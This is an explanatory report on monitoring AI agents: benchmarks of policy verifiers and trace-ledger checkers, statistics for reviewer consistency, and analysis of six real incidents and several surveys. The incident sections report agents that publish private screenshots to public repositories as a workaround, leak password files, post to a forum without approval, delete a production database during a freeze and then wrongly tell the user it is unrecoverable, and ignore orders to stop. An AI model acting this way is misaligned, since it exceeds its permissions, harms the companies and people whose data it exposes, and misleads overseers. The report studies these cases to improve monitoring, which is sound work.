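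The researchers tested PolicyGuide with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. They compared it with an unguided agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which reads the whole conversation but checks only calls that change data. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded.

| Domain | No guide | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
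| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain is in telecom, where more than half of the requirements involve a fixed order of steps. In retail, where almost none do, the differences are too small to rule out chance. The gap between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard on airline tasks is also too small to rule out chance.

On 40 telecom tasks, putting the graph in the agent's instructions raised pass^4 from 25.0% to 32.5%, while using the separate verifier raised it to 67.5%. On 40 retail tasks, adding the graph to the instructions lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%. A company that pastes a flowchart into its agent's instructions may therefore see little improvement or even worse results.

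An agent can complete a task even if it skips a required step, so the researchers also checked the telecom traces for compliance. Two of them independently listed the steps the policy required and their order, then agreed on a common version. They applied it to 160 runs of each system.

| System | Successful runs with every required step | All runs that succeeded with every required step |
|---|---|---|
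| No guide | 35.4% | 17.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| PolicyGuide | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The unguided agent skipped a step or did one out of order in almost two-thirds of its successful runs, so a company that checks only whether its invoices end up paid would miss most of these violations. PolicyGuide greatly improved compliance, but more than two in five of its runs still failed or broke the procedure. The people who built the system also wrote the checklist, so the result calls for some caution, though the gap in compliance is wide.

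With PolicyGuide, tasks took more than five times as long, and the verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task. If an invoice took as much checking as a customer conversation, the accounts-payable company would pay $340 to $560 a day. Kang and colleagues describe PolicyGuide as a "probabilistic aid" and warn that it "should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions". In their tests, the agent could continue if the verifier crashed.

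### Checking old traces against new rules

Companies often write a rule after something has gone wrong, then want to know whether the same thing happened before. Having a language model reread every stored trace for each new rule is expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method. One model, the writer, reads each trace once, without being given any rules, and produces a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. Later, a second model, the reader, receives a rule and the ledger and gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

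The researchers used 900 traces from three benchmarks. For most rules, a script determined the correct verdict from the tool results, so those labels did not depend on anyone's opinion. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless trace, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

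A fairly small open model with 12 billion parameters served as both writer and reader. The model did at least as well with ledgers written as plain narrative as with full traces on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. The table shows its results on four rules that, like the approval rule, require combining several facts, alongside those of a model with 31 billion parameters that read the full traces.

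| Rule | Small model, ledger | Small model, full trace | Larger model, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email to an outside address that the user did not mention | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| No email to anyone the user did not mention | 0.840 | 0.591 | 0.630 |
| No unmentioned address in a spreadsheet | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.649 |
| No payments totalling more than $100 | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.986 |

The ledger's advantage comes mostly from the second rule. Every method did well on the payment rule, which is closest to the split invoice, and the larger model did best. The larger model also did best on a different set of rules that required counting orders and adding up amounts.

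A summary can work better than the original partly because it is shorter. A check on one of the longer traces takes about 2,100 tokens with a ledger and 30,000 without. When the researchers gave the reader the complete log of tool calls as well as the ledger, accuracy on the four rules in the table fell by an average of 0.086.

These scores are still too low for daily monitoring of rare violations. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of such rules, compared with 45% for the larger model and 6% for the small model reading full traces. In accounts payable, that would mean about 100 false alarms and one or two real ones a day. The method is better suited to a single search after an incident, because investigators can start with the highest suspicion scores.

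Checking a single rule takes slightly more tokens with the ledger than with rereading (34,000 instead of 30,000) because the ledger has to be written first. From the second rule onwards, the ledger uses fewer tokens. Checking eight rules separately takes 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per trace with the ledger, against 240,000 with rereading. The saving largely disappears if the company already has all its rules, because it can check them together. With ten rules in one request, rereading was about as accurate as the ledger and used about the same number of tokens.

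If the writer leaves a fact out of the ledger, it is missing from every later check. In one case, a ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to check a spending rule. Other ledgers did not record whether the agent or the customer had taken an action. For two rules that required judging content, including one against sending private information to other people, the narrative ledger scored 0.127 lower than rereading. The narrative ledger would therefore be a poor way to look for leaks like the photographer's. Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the original traces and to protect the ledgers just as carefully, because the ledgers also contain personal data.

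A company may not need a language model to write the summary for rules about a single action. When the logs recorded each call's arguments, a script that listed the calls with their recipients and amounts scored 0.963 on one set of these rules, compared with 0.938 for the narrative ledger. The script did no better than guessing (0.496) on rules that combined several facts, partly because it left out the user's messages.

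### Choosing between a formula and a model

The approval rule doesn't say whether the invoice amount includes tax. Suppose an invoice comes to €9,900 before tax and €11,880 with it. Whoever writes the formula has to decide which amount counts, and the checker will apply that decision to every invoice. A model can start checking invoices without that decision, but it may count the tax on one and leave it out on another. If the company knows which amount it wants to use, it should write that down, whichever method it chooses.

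Where judgement is unavoidable, the model's judgement may be poor. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failed runs and traced ten of them to the verifier transferring the customer to a human too early, a decision that the telecom policy describes vaguely.

Missing events affect the two methods differently. If the approver gives consent by phone, a formal checker will flag a proper payment. A model may find an email that mentions the call and accept the payment, but it might also accept an attacker's false claim. PolicyGuide's verifier reduces this risk by accepting facts about an account only from tool results and relying on users' messages only for their own choices and consent.

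Approvals often exist only as text. In 52.5% of the 1,980 τ-bench traces that Kekatos and colleagues examined, the user gave explicit permission before a change. No tool recorded this permission, so a checker that read only tool calls would have flagged all these changes. A language model could turn such messages into approval events for a formal checker. Sistla and colleagues suggest a similar combination for Tether, and note that its guarantees would then depend on the model's accuracy. For invoices, it would be simpler to have the approver press a button that records the invoice number, the amount and the time.

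Running a formal checker takes very little computing time. Even at its slowest in the tests, MonPoly processed 52,000 events per second. At that rate, it could check 4,000 tool calls, a busy day's worth in accounts payable, in less than a tenth of a second. Most of the effort goes into writing and maintaining the rules. Tether's test policy has 24 rules, plus lists of permitted files and websites for each task. Sistla and colleagues recall that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop.

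Formal alarms are also easier to explain. The alarm at event 4 comes with an invoice number, an amount and a missing approval, and a clerk can confirm all three in the company's records. If the alarm is wrong, the fault is in the formula or in an event, and a programmer can correct it permanently. PolicyGuide's verifier gives evidence for each step it marks complete, which a reviewer can also check. But improving a model's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will judge the next similar case correctly.

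A formal checker is better suited to the approval rule, provided the company records invoices and approvals as events. A language model is more useful for rules about what an email says or whether the agent made a reasonable effort, with a person reviewing its alarms.

### Measuring how consistent a reviewer is

Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC events through MonPoly and three other checkers, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. Sistla and colleagues, by contrast, found that Auto Mode could reach different verdicts on the same run. The verifier in PolicyGuide and the models in the ledger study ran at temperature 0, which reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it on a shared server. A company that uses a model as a reviewer therefore needs to measure how much the model's verdicts vary.

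It can do this by having the model judge each of a set of traces several times, with the same rule and the same instructions. If the model judges a trace n times and flags it c times, the share of pairs of judgements that disagree is

2c(n − c) / (n(n − 1))

This is 0 if all the judgements of a trace agree. Its average over all the traces is the chance that two reviews of the same trace will conflict.

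Consistent judgements can still be wrong, so people also have to label the traces. The table shows possible results for four invoices, each judged ten times, assuming the company's limit includes tax.

| Trace | Label | Times flagged | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,340 cleaning bill, paid once | Complies | 0 | 0% |
| €12,000 invoice, two payments, no approval | Violation | 7 | 47% |
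| €12,000 invoice, paid after a colleague wrote that the approver "won't mind" | Violation | 5 | 56% |
| €11,880 invoice, €9,900 before tax, no approval | Violation | 0 | 0% |

Two reviews of the same trace conflict 26% of the time on average, and the model catches 40% of the violations. It gives the same wrong verdict on the last invoice in every review.

Repeating the review can help with the split invoice. If the model flags it 70% of the time, a majority of three judgements will flag it 78% of the time. A harmless trace that the model flags 10% of the time will be flagged by a majority only 3% of the time. But voting triples the number of reviews and makes errors more frequent on traces that the model usually gets wrong. It makes no difference for the invoice paid on a colleague's word, which both the model and a majority of three would flag half the time. It also doesn't help with the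 last invoice, because the company first has to tell the model to include tax.

The set of traces should contain many more violations than ordinary work does, for example 100 real or planted violations and 100 harmless traces that resemble them. Judging each trace ten times doesn't make the estimate of recall much more precise, because it adds no new cases.

At least two people should label the traces separately, as Kang and colleagues did with their checklist. The share of traces on which they agree can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose each labels 10 of 200 ordinary traces as violations, and they agree on 194 of the 200, or 97%. Two people who picked ten traces at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

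(0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. If the labellers often disagree, the rule is probably unclear, and the company should rewrite it before concluding that the model is at fault.

Another test is to change the rule instead of repeating the same request. If the company raises the limit from €10,000 to €15,000, the verdict on the unapproved €12,000 invoice should change. If the edit doesn't affect this invoice, the verdict should stay the same. Nagarajan and colleagues tested 50 pairs of rules of each kind. When the verdict should have changed, the ledger reader was right on both versions in 88% of pairs, against 60% for the same model reading full traces. When it should have stayed the same, the ledger reader was right on both in 74% of pairs, against 86% for the model reading full traces. So a model that gives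 the same answer every time under one wording of a rule can still be unreliable when the company edits the rule.

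## Incident reports from companies

Experiments on leaks and broken rules mostly use invented companies and tasks designed to provoke a failure. Reports of real incidents are better evidence of how a failure starts in ordinary work, how long it goes on and who notices it. Six incidents from July 2025 to November 2026 have enough public evidence to compare, although its quality varies a good deal. Nobody has tested monitors on these incidents, so any judgement about which monitor could have caught one is an inference from the published facts.

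### Faults in the vendor's software

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's email and documents. A company can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops it from processing anything with a certain label, such as "Confidential". In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules. Copilot Chat has much less autonomy than the accounts-payable agent, since it answers a question and then waits for the next one.

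Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory dated 3 February and was still rolling out a fix on 10 February, so the fault lasted at least 20 days. It is unclear when the fault began. The radio station WFMD gives 21 January, but that is more likely the date of the first complaint. Office365ITPros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although the advisory covered its own system.

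Microsoft and its critics disagree about how serious the Copilot bug was. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft added, in a statement to the technology outlet CyberGuy that WFMD published, that the user had written the emails. Office Watch objects, in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*, that the fault disabled a protection that regulated industries may rely on, and that Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers it affected. Even if Microsoft is right, this was a data leak, because labelled emails reached a system that the companies' rules barred from processing them.

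Customers had written their rules, but Microsoft's software did not enforce them. A customer's own gateway would probably have recorded nothing, since Copilot reads the mail inside Microsoft's service. A planted message therefore seems the most promising monitor. The Office365ITPros author sent an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The same test in January would presumably have exposed the fault at the first attempt, because the fault was in ordinary code and did not depend on a model's variable output. The test has to cover every folder, because a company that planted its message only in the inbox would have wrongly concluded that the rule worked.

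xAI's coding agent Grok Build also moved data without any decision by the model. In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab intercepted the program's network traffic and found that it was uploading entire repositories to xAI. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them, which may include passwords that someone deleted from the current version long ago.

The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes a test on a 12 GB repository whose files the model never read. Grok Build exchanged about 192 KB with the model, but over a separate connection it sent 5.10 GiB to a storage service run by xAI, in 73 pieces of about 75 MB each. Cereblab had also planted a file containing a unique marker and instructed the agent not to open it. An intercepted upload contained that file word for word, along with the project's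 full history, and a second repository gave the same result. Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash* reports a claim by another engineer, Hari, that the program uploaded his code in a session with no tool calls.

Turning off "Improve the model", the privacy setting users were most likely to try, did not stop the upload. The setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data. In cereblab's tests of rival products, Claude Code and Codex sent no such bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

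On 13 July the same version of the program stopped uploading, after xAI changed a setting on its server. Six further tests found no uploads. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports that xAI dates the change to 12 July, that it later published the program's code, and that Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. It is not known how long the uploads had been going on.

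The extent of the uploads is also in dispute. Cereblab's captures prove that xAI's server received and stored the project's tracked files and their history. Cereblab does not claim that xAI trained on them or that its staff read them. The Decoder cites a user who reported that documents, photos and password databases were uploaded too. xAI replied that it never stores code from enterprise teams that use its "zero data retention" option. IBTimes UK's *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Repositories When It Only Needed Parts* points out that other accounts can't get that option and that the reply did not address data users might already have sent.

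The upload took place outside the loop of model outputs and tool calls, so the agent's trace would have been little help and a gateway between the agent and its tools would have missed it. A monitor in the operating system or on the company's network would have been the most likely to catch it, because several gigabytes from a program that normally sends kilobytes would stand out, though an upload from a small project might not. Before letting staff use a new agent, a company could also test it as cereblab did, by planting a marked file, intercepting the traffic and searching it for the marker.

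### Leaks during ordinary work

Agents' own choices caused the incident that the security firm Glow calls PixelLeak. Developers who change how a program looks often attach before-and-after screenshots so that colleagues can review the change. GitHub, a website where companies store code, let people attach images through a web browser but not through the typed commands that coding agents use. Some agents worked around this by putting the screenshots in a public repository, where reviewers and everyone else could see them.

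Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in more than 900 repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports 343 organisations. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent published images showing a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial services firm included a withdrawal screen for a named client.

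In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began to use the workaround and publish screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen of them had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, and applied it to every development task. The agents uploaded over 1,000 screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release. A stored instruction makes the same leak likely on every run, whereas an improvised solution might vary. It also makes the leak easier to find, because even a small random audit of traces is likely to include a fault that recurs this often.

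No company in Glow's account found its own leak. Glow began to notify the organisations on 9 September, when the manufacturer's images were still online. If the software vendor's images also stayed up until then, they were public for about two months. Security teams missed the images partly because, in 93% of cases, they were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, which the company's audits didn't cover. Glow therefore advises companies to include the personal accounts of current and former employees in their audits.

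Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code, running the model Opus 5. The agent had to change the colour of a heading in a private copy of the game Minesweeper and show the result. It noted in its reasoning that reviewers could not see images stored in the private repository, "so I created a new public repo". The passage Glow quotes covers whether reviewers could open the images, but not who else could.

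Glow says this reasoning is representative of agents at many of the affected organisations. That may well be true, but Glow presumably inferred it from the laboratory test, since published images don't contain an agent's reasoning. A successful reproduction shows only that the model can behave this way. A company would have to repeat the task many times to find out how often it does.

The size of the leak is hard to verify. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) notes that Glow has not revealed how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders downloaded any. Glow sells security software for the computers on which agents run, so it benefits from attention to the problem. Accounts also conflict on whether GitHub still lacks a command for attaching images, which was the original obstacle. According to Mynavi News, GitHub added one on 1 September that coding agents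 can use, though it does not work with the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, written after Glow's report, still describes the command as missing for private repositories. Either way, agents that have saved the old method as a skill may keep using it.

The harness was probably the best place to catch this leak. Its trace would usually contain the command that created a public repository, and a fixed rule could hold any such command until a person approved it. Text-based DLP would have found nothing in a screenshot, and a monitor in the operating system would have recorded encrypted traffic to GitHub, which developers use routinely.

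A rule about one command would not have been enough at every affected organisation, because about a third had developers who used a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. If an agent ran this program, its trace might contain only the program's name. Information-flow tracking would be more robust, because a screenshot of private software would keep the label "private" whichever program uploaded it. Both methods require the company to control the agent's software on each employee's computer, such as the developer's laptop where the manufacturer's agent ran. Glow's researchers recommend in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) that the security team, not each developer, decide whether agents may work unattended.

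An agent can also leak data repeatedly without publishing anything. In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described a coding assistant that sent a file of passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer had asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. Following the project's instructions, the assistant opened a configuration file to get an access token, a code that would let it read the changes. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file each time, so the contents went to the company that ran the model.

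Later the assistant worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, which often include passwords), and this exposed more credentials. It then reported that it had "leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them.

This is a vendor's account of an unnamed customer, and nobody independent has confirmed it. NordLayer credits the discovery to AI Scout, its product for monitoring the use of AI at work. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* describes AI Scout as able to redact or block sensitive prompts before anyone submits them, so it is unclear why ten sessions went ahead. Perhaps the customer used the product only to observe, or its blocking applies to what employees type and not to what an agent reads from a disk. It is also unclear whether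 the customer had approved the AI service. If the customer's rules allowed passwords to be sent to that service, which would be surprising, this was bad practice but not a data leak.

Going by NordLayer's account, an ordinary pattern-based DLP check could probably have caught the first session, because the assistant copied the passwords unchanged and many access tokens have a recognisable format. The check would have to scan the prompts the harness sends to the model, since DLP on the company's email would never have received the file. A monitor in the operating system could have recorded that the assistant opened the file, but a harmless run would have opened it too, because the assistant needed one token from it. Storing that token in its own file would have prevented most of the leak.

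Two accounts of NordLayer's second example differ on whether the agent or an employee was responsible. A company had blocked an assistant's official connection to its internal documentation. In TechRadar's summary, the agent bypassed the block, but in the fuller account, an employee asked whether creating a new access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it would. A gateway on the official connection would have recorded only the refusal. The documentation system's own log was probably the only record of both attempts, and it may have attributed the successful one to the employee.

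### Actions without permission

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical problem that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, and the answer was wrong. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who had no permission to see it. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

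*Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (Landymore) and *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* (The Decoder) report that the exposure lasted nearly two hours. *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* (ITPro) gives more than two hours. All three draw on reporting by The Information, so the difference probably comes from paraphrasing. It is unclear from these accounts who noticed the exposure or how.

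Press reports differ more seriously on whether the agent exposed the data. Landymore begins by attributing the exposure to the agent, while ITPro's headline attributes it to the engineer who trusted the agent's advice. Meta's spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson also said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the incident. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentions other, unspecified problems that contributed to the incident. A source also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made data public.

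These statements are compatible if they refer to two separate events. The agent broke a rule by posting the answer, assuming Meta required approval for such posts. The data leak came later, through a change that a person made. Meta describes the agent's part a little generously, since posting to a forum is an action, and the engineer had not approved it.

A monitor in the harness could probably have stopped the first event. The rule "post only after the user approves the text" has the same form as the rule about approving invoices, and a program can check it without understanding the answer. The check would not have revealed that the advice was wrong, so if the engineer had approved the post after a quick glance, the rest could still have happened. The second event would most likely appear in the access-control system's log, where a change that suddenly gives many people new permissions should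 raise an alarm, whoever makes it. A monitor that examined only agents' actions would have missed the exposure. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, because "it just needed a human to trust its output".

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's coding agent to build an application. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the application's live data, during a code freeze, when he had forbidden any changes. Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent told him that he could not recover the data, but he later restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

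The mistake Replit's agent made about recovery shows that an agent can be wrong about an incident it caused. It gave its user false information about the damage, whereas the assistant in NordLayer's account correctly reported its own leak. Investigators can use a model's account of what it has done as a lead, but the database's own log is better evidence.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. The same was true of the orders that Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, gave to an agent called OpenClaw in February 2026. By her account, relayed by Landymore and The Decoder, the agent deleted emails against her instructions and ignored her commands to stop. A formal checker could probably have prevented the Replit deletion by tracking when a freeze was in effect and blocking every change to the live database during it, but the user would have had to declare the freeze in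 a form that software can read. Denying the agent permission to delete live data would have been simpler and would also have worked outside a freeze.

### What each record would have contained

The table shows the most that each record would probably have contained about the six incidents. All the entries are inferences that assume the record was collected and content logging was on.

| Incident | Gateway | Harness's trace | Operating system | Log of the application or service |
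|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Nothing | Labelled emails, in Microsoft's hands | Nothing | Emails that Copilot opened, if Microsoft logs them |
| Grok Build | Nothing | Nothing | A very large upload | The upload, in xAI's hands |
| PixelLeak | Usually nothing | The command that published the images | Ordinary traffic to GitHub | A public repository, usually in an employee's account |
| NordLayer's passwords | Usually nothing | The whole file | The opening of the file | The prompts, in the AI service's hands |
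| Meta | The post, if the forum tool used a gateway | The post and the missing approval | Very little | The post and the later change of access |
| Replit | The deletion, if the database tool used a gateway | The freeze and the deletion | Very little | The deletion |

In five of the six incidents, the harness's trace would have contained a decisive step, but the company using the agent does not always have that trace. Microsoft runs Copilot's harness, and Replit hosts its own agent. In the sixth incident, Grok Build's, the harness itself was at fault, so a company that relied only on traces would have had to trust the program that was sending its files away.

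Gateways do badly because few of the decisive steps were requests to an outside tool server. Agents read files and ran commands directly, and Toyoda and colleagues found that a basic gateway does not check those routes. Six incidents are far too few to rank the positions in general, and four of them involve coding agents, which can run commands that an office agent might not be able to run. The results would be different for an accounts-payable agent with four tools behind one gateway.

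A record is also of little use if nobody checks it. According to NordLayer, the same passwords passed through the assistant's sessions for three weeks. The trace of any one of those sessions would have been enough to identify the leak.

### Rates and unnoticed incidents

We can't calculate a rate from a count of incidents without knowing how many runs there were. Glow found images from more than 300 organisations, but nobody has published how many organisations asked agents to provide screenshots, or how often the agents used a private route or reported that they could not attach an image. The images could have come from a workaround that agents choose on almost every such task, or from one they choose very rarely across an enormous number of tasks. Office365ITPros reports 15 million paid Copilot seats, but that figure counts all the users who might have encountered the fault, rather than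 those who did.

The number of public reports also depends on how often people notice an incident and publish it. Suppose 1,000 companies each have 100 leaks a year and one leak in 10,000 becomes public. There would be ten public reports that year. There would also be ten if each company had one leak and one in 100 became public. A rise in reports from one year to the next could therefore mean that agents are leaking more, that more companies use them, or that more security firms are looking for leaks.

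Incidents that become public are also a biased sample. PixelLeak left images where an outside firm could find them, and Grok Build sent traffic that any user could intercept on their own computer. Copilot displayed the forbidden summaries to the people who had written the emails. The email with the photographer's account number would leave no such evidence, and the project manager who received it has no reason to complain. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, agents generally leaked more to coworkers than to outsiders, so the leaks that outsiders are least likely to discover may be among the most common.

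Split payments are also harder to notice than a deleted database. Lemkin could hardly overlook his missing data, but if the agent pays a €14,800 invoice in two halves without approval, the supplier is satisfied and the accounts balance.

Several articles about one incident can look like independent confirmation when they share a single source. The press coverage of PixelLeak rests on Glow's report, and most of the detail about Grok Build comes from cereblab. Public incident registers have the same problem. *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets*, an entry in a register run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely an AI-generated summary of press articles. It classifies the incident as harm that has already occurred and mentions exposed secrets, but omits that the secrets in cereblab's test were fake. The classification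 is defensible because real users did upload real code, but a count of such entries is a count of news summaries.

News reports can differ even on the cause of an incident. Landymore blames Amazon's coding agent for at least two outages at Amazon Web Services. The Decoder says agent-driven changes contributed to one 13-hour outage, while Engadget describes the agent's involvement in a 13-hour outage as apparently coincidental. A count of outages caused by agents would therefore differ from article to article.

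Case reports are more useful for deciding what to test. The accounts-payable company could put a labelled message in every mail folder, give the agent a task it can't complete without using a forbidden route, or declare a payment freeze and then send it an urgent invoice. Unlike the original incidents, these tests have a known number of runs, so the company can calculate a failure rate.

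## Surveys and large-scale counts

Surveys and automated counts start from a known total, unlike incident reports, which can't show how common leaks and broken rules are because nobody knows how many runs took place. Most surveys count companies rather than runs, though, so a company with one leak in a million runs counts the same as a company with a leak every day.

### How many companies use agents

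*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, which McKinsey weighted by each country's contribution to world GDP.

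Adoption figures depend heavily on whom a survey reaches. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their company regularly used AI of some kind. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed a random sample of 2,112 British businesses in late 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Only 21% had adopted any AI tools, and only 45% of those with 250 or more employees had. Part of the gap comes from differences in company size, country and date. People who work with AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

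### What security staff report

On 4 November 2026, the security company BlackFog published a survey on data exposure that it had commissioned from Sapio Research. Sapio questioned 400 IT security decision-makers in September, half in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* gives the main results.

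| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data exposed through an AI tool | 47% |
| Company-approved tool involved | 77% of those |
| Can identify users or departments sending data to AI tools | 62% |
| Can produce any record of the types of data that left | 48% |
| Agents acting for employees fall outside existing controls | 56% |
| Can block or restrict unapproved tools | 54% |

Almost all the companies (98%) had a policy on AI use, but 35% had no technical means of enforcing their written rules about what staff must not enter into prompts.

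The 47% covers data exposed through any AI tool, not just agents, so it would include an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* points out that the research does not specify when the incidents happened or establish whether any information became public. Neither article gives the wording of the questions or explains how Sapio found its respondents. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but a result from volunteers could be much further off.

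It is also unclear how many of the other 53%, who reported no exposure, could have known about one. Across the whole sample, 52% did not claim to have any record of what had left. The published figures don't show how these two groups overlap, so anywhere from 5% to 52% of the sample could be in both.

SailPoint, which sells software for managing access to company systems, published the wording of its questions. SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) dates from May 2025, so it describes older agents. Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and paid them a token amount. It asked which actions their company's agents had performed "beyond its intended scope" and offered a list:

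- 39% chose access to unintended systems
- 33% chose access to inappropriate data
- 31% chose sharing inappropriate data
- 23% chose revealing access credentials
- 20% chose "never performed an unintended action"

The text of the SailPoint report describes the 39% as access to "unauthorized" systems, but the option in its chart was "unintended". An agent can use a system that nobody expected it to use without breaking a rule, if it has permission. The report's headline figure, that 80% of companies had seen unintended actions, counts everyone who didn't choose "never". It therefore includes people who reported only that an agent had used the internet, which was another option on the list.

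### Sponsors and guesswork

BlackFog sells technology to prevent unauthorised data transfers, and both companies' surveys conclude that businesses need the kind of product the sponsor sells. A sponsor can influence the published findings without inventing responses, by choosing the questions, the answer options and the headline, or by withholding a reassuring result.

A poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association with no monitoring to sell, is a useful check on the vendors' claim that many companies lack basic information about their AI systems. It covered more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. Only 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. This supports the vendors' claim, although ISACA may also benefit from such worries because it sells training and qualifications.

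In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents chose "don't know" when asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did so when asked how people in their organisation oversaw AI decisions. SailPoint's chart of unintended actions has no "don't know" option, even though 34% of SailPoint's respondents said their company could not track all the data an agent accessed, and another 14% didn't know whether it could. These respondents can only guess whether an agent has opened the wrong file. Lichtenberg (2026) reports a similar problem in a survey for the technology company Thales, in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was.

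Guesses by respondents can make a survey's result too high or too low. Suppose a survey reaches 400 companies, of which 100 have had a leak. Half of the 400 keep good records and answer correctly, with 50 saying yes and 150 saying no. The other 200 have no records. If half of those guess yes, 150 companies in total report a leak, or 37.5%, when the true figure is 25%. If they all assume that nothing has happened, the result is 12.5%. Surveying more companies wouldn't correct either error.

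### Why better monitoring can look worse

Even careful, honest survey answers can mislead, because a company can report only the leaks it has detected. If two companies each have ten leaks in a year, the one that detects more of them will report more.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leaks | 10 | 10 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Reported leaks | 8 | 1 |

Company A looks eight times worse than company B, although the only difference between them is that A has better monitoring. This is detection bias, and it distorts trends as well as comparisons between companies. If company B halves its leaks to five and raises its detection rate to 80%, its reports rise from one to four.

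Answers to a yes-or-no question also depend on how well companies detect leaks. Suppose every company has two leaks. If each leak has an 80% chance of detection, 96% of companies will detect at least one and answer yes. If the chance is 10%, only 19% will.

DSIT's figures fit this pattern. Among large businesses, 91% use security monitoring tools or monitor user activity, compared with 48% of all businesses. Large businesses also report more breaches or attacks (69% against 43%). They are probably attacked more often too, so the figures can't show how much of the difference comes from monitoring. DSIT warns that its survey counts only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report. DSIT publishes its questionnaire, which makes its results much easier to assess than BlackFog's. In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), though,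 the Office for Statistics Regulation asks DSIT to state margins of error more plainly.

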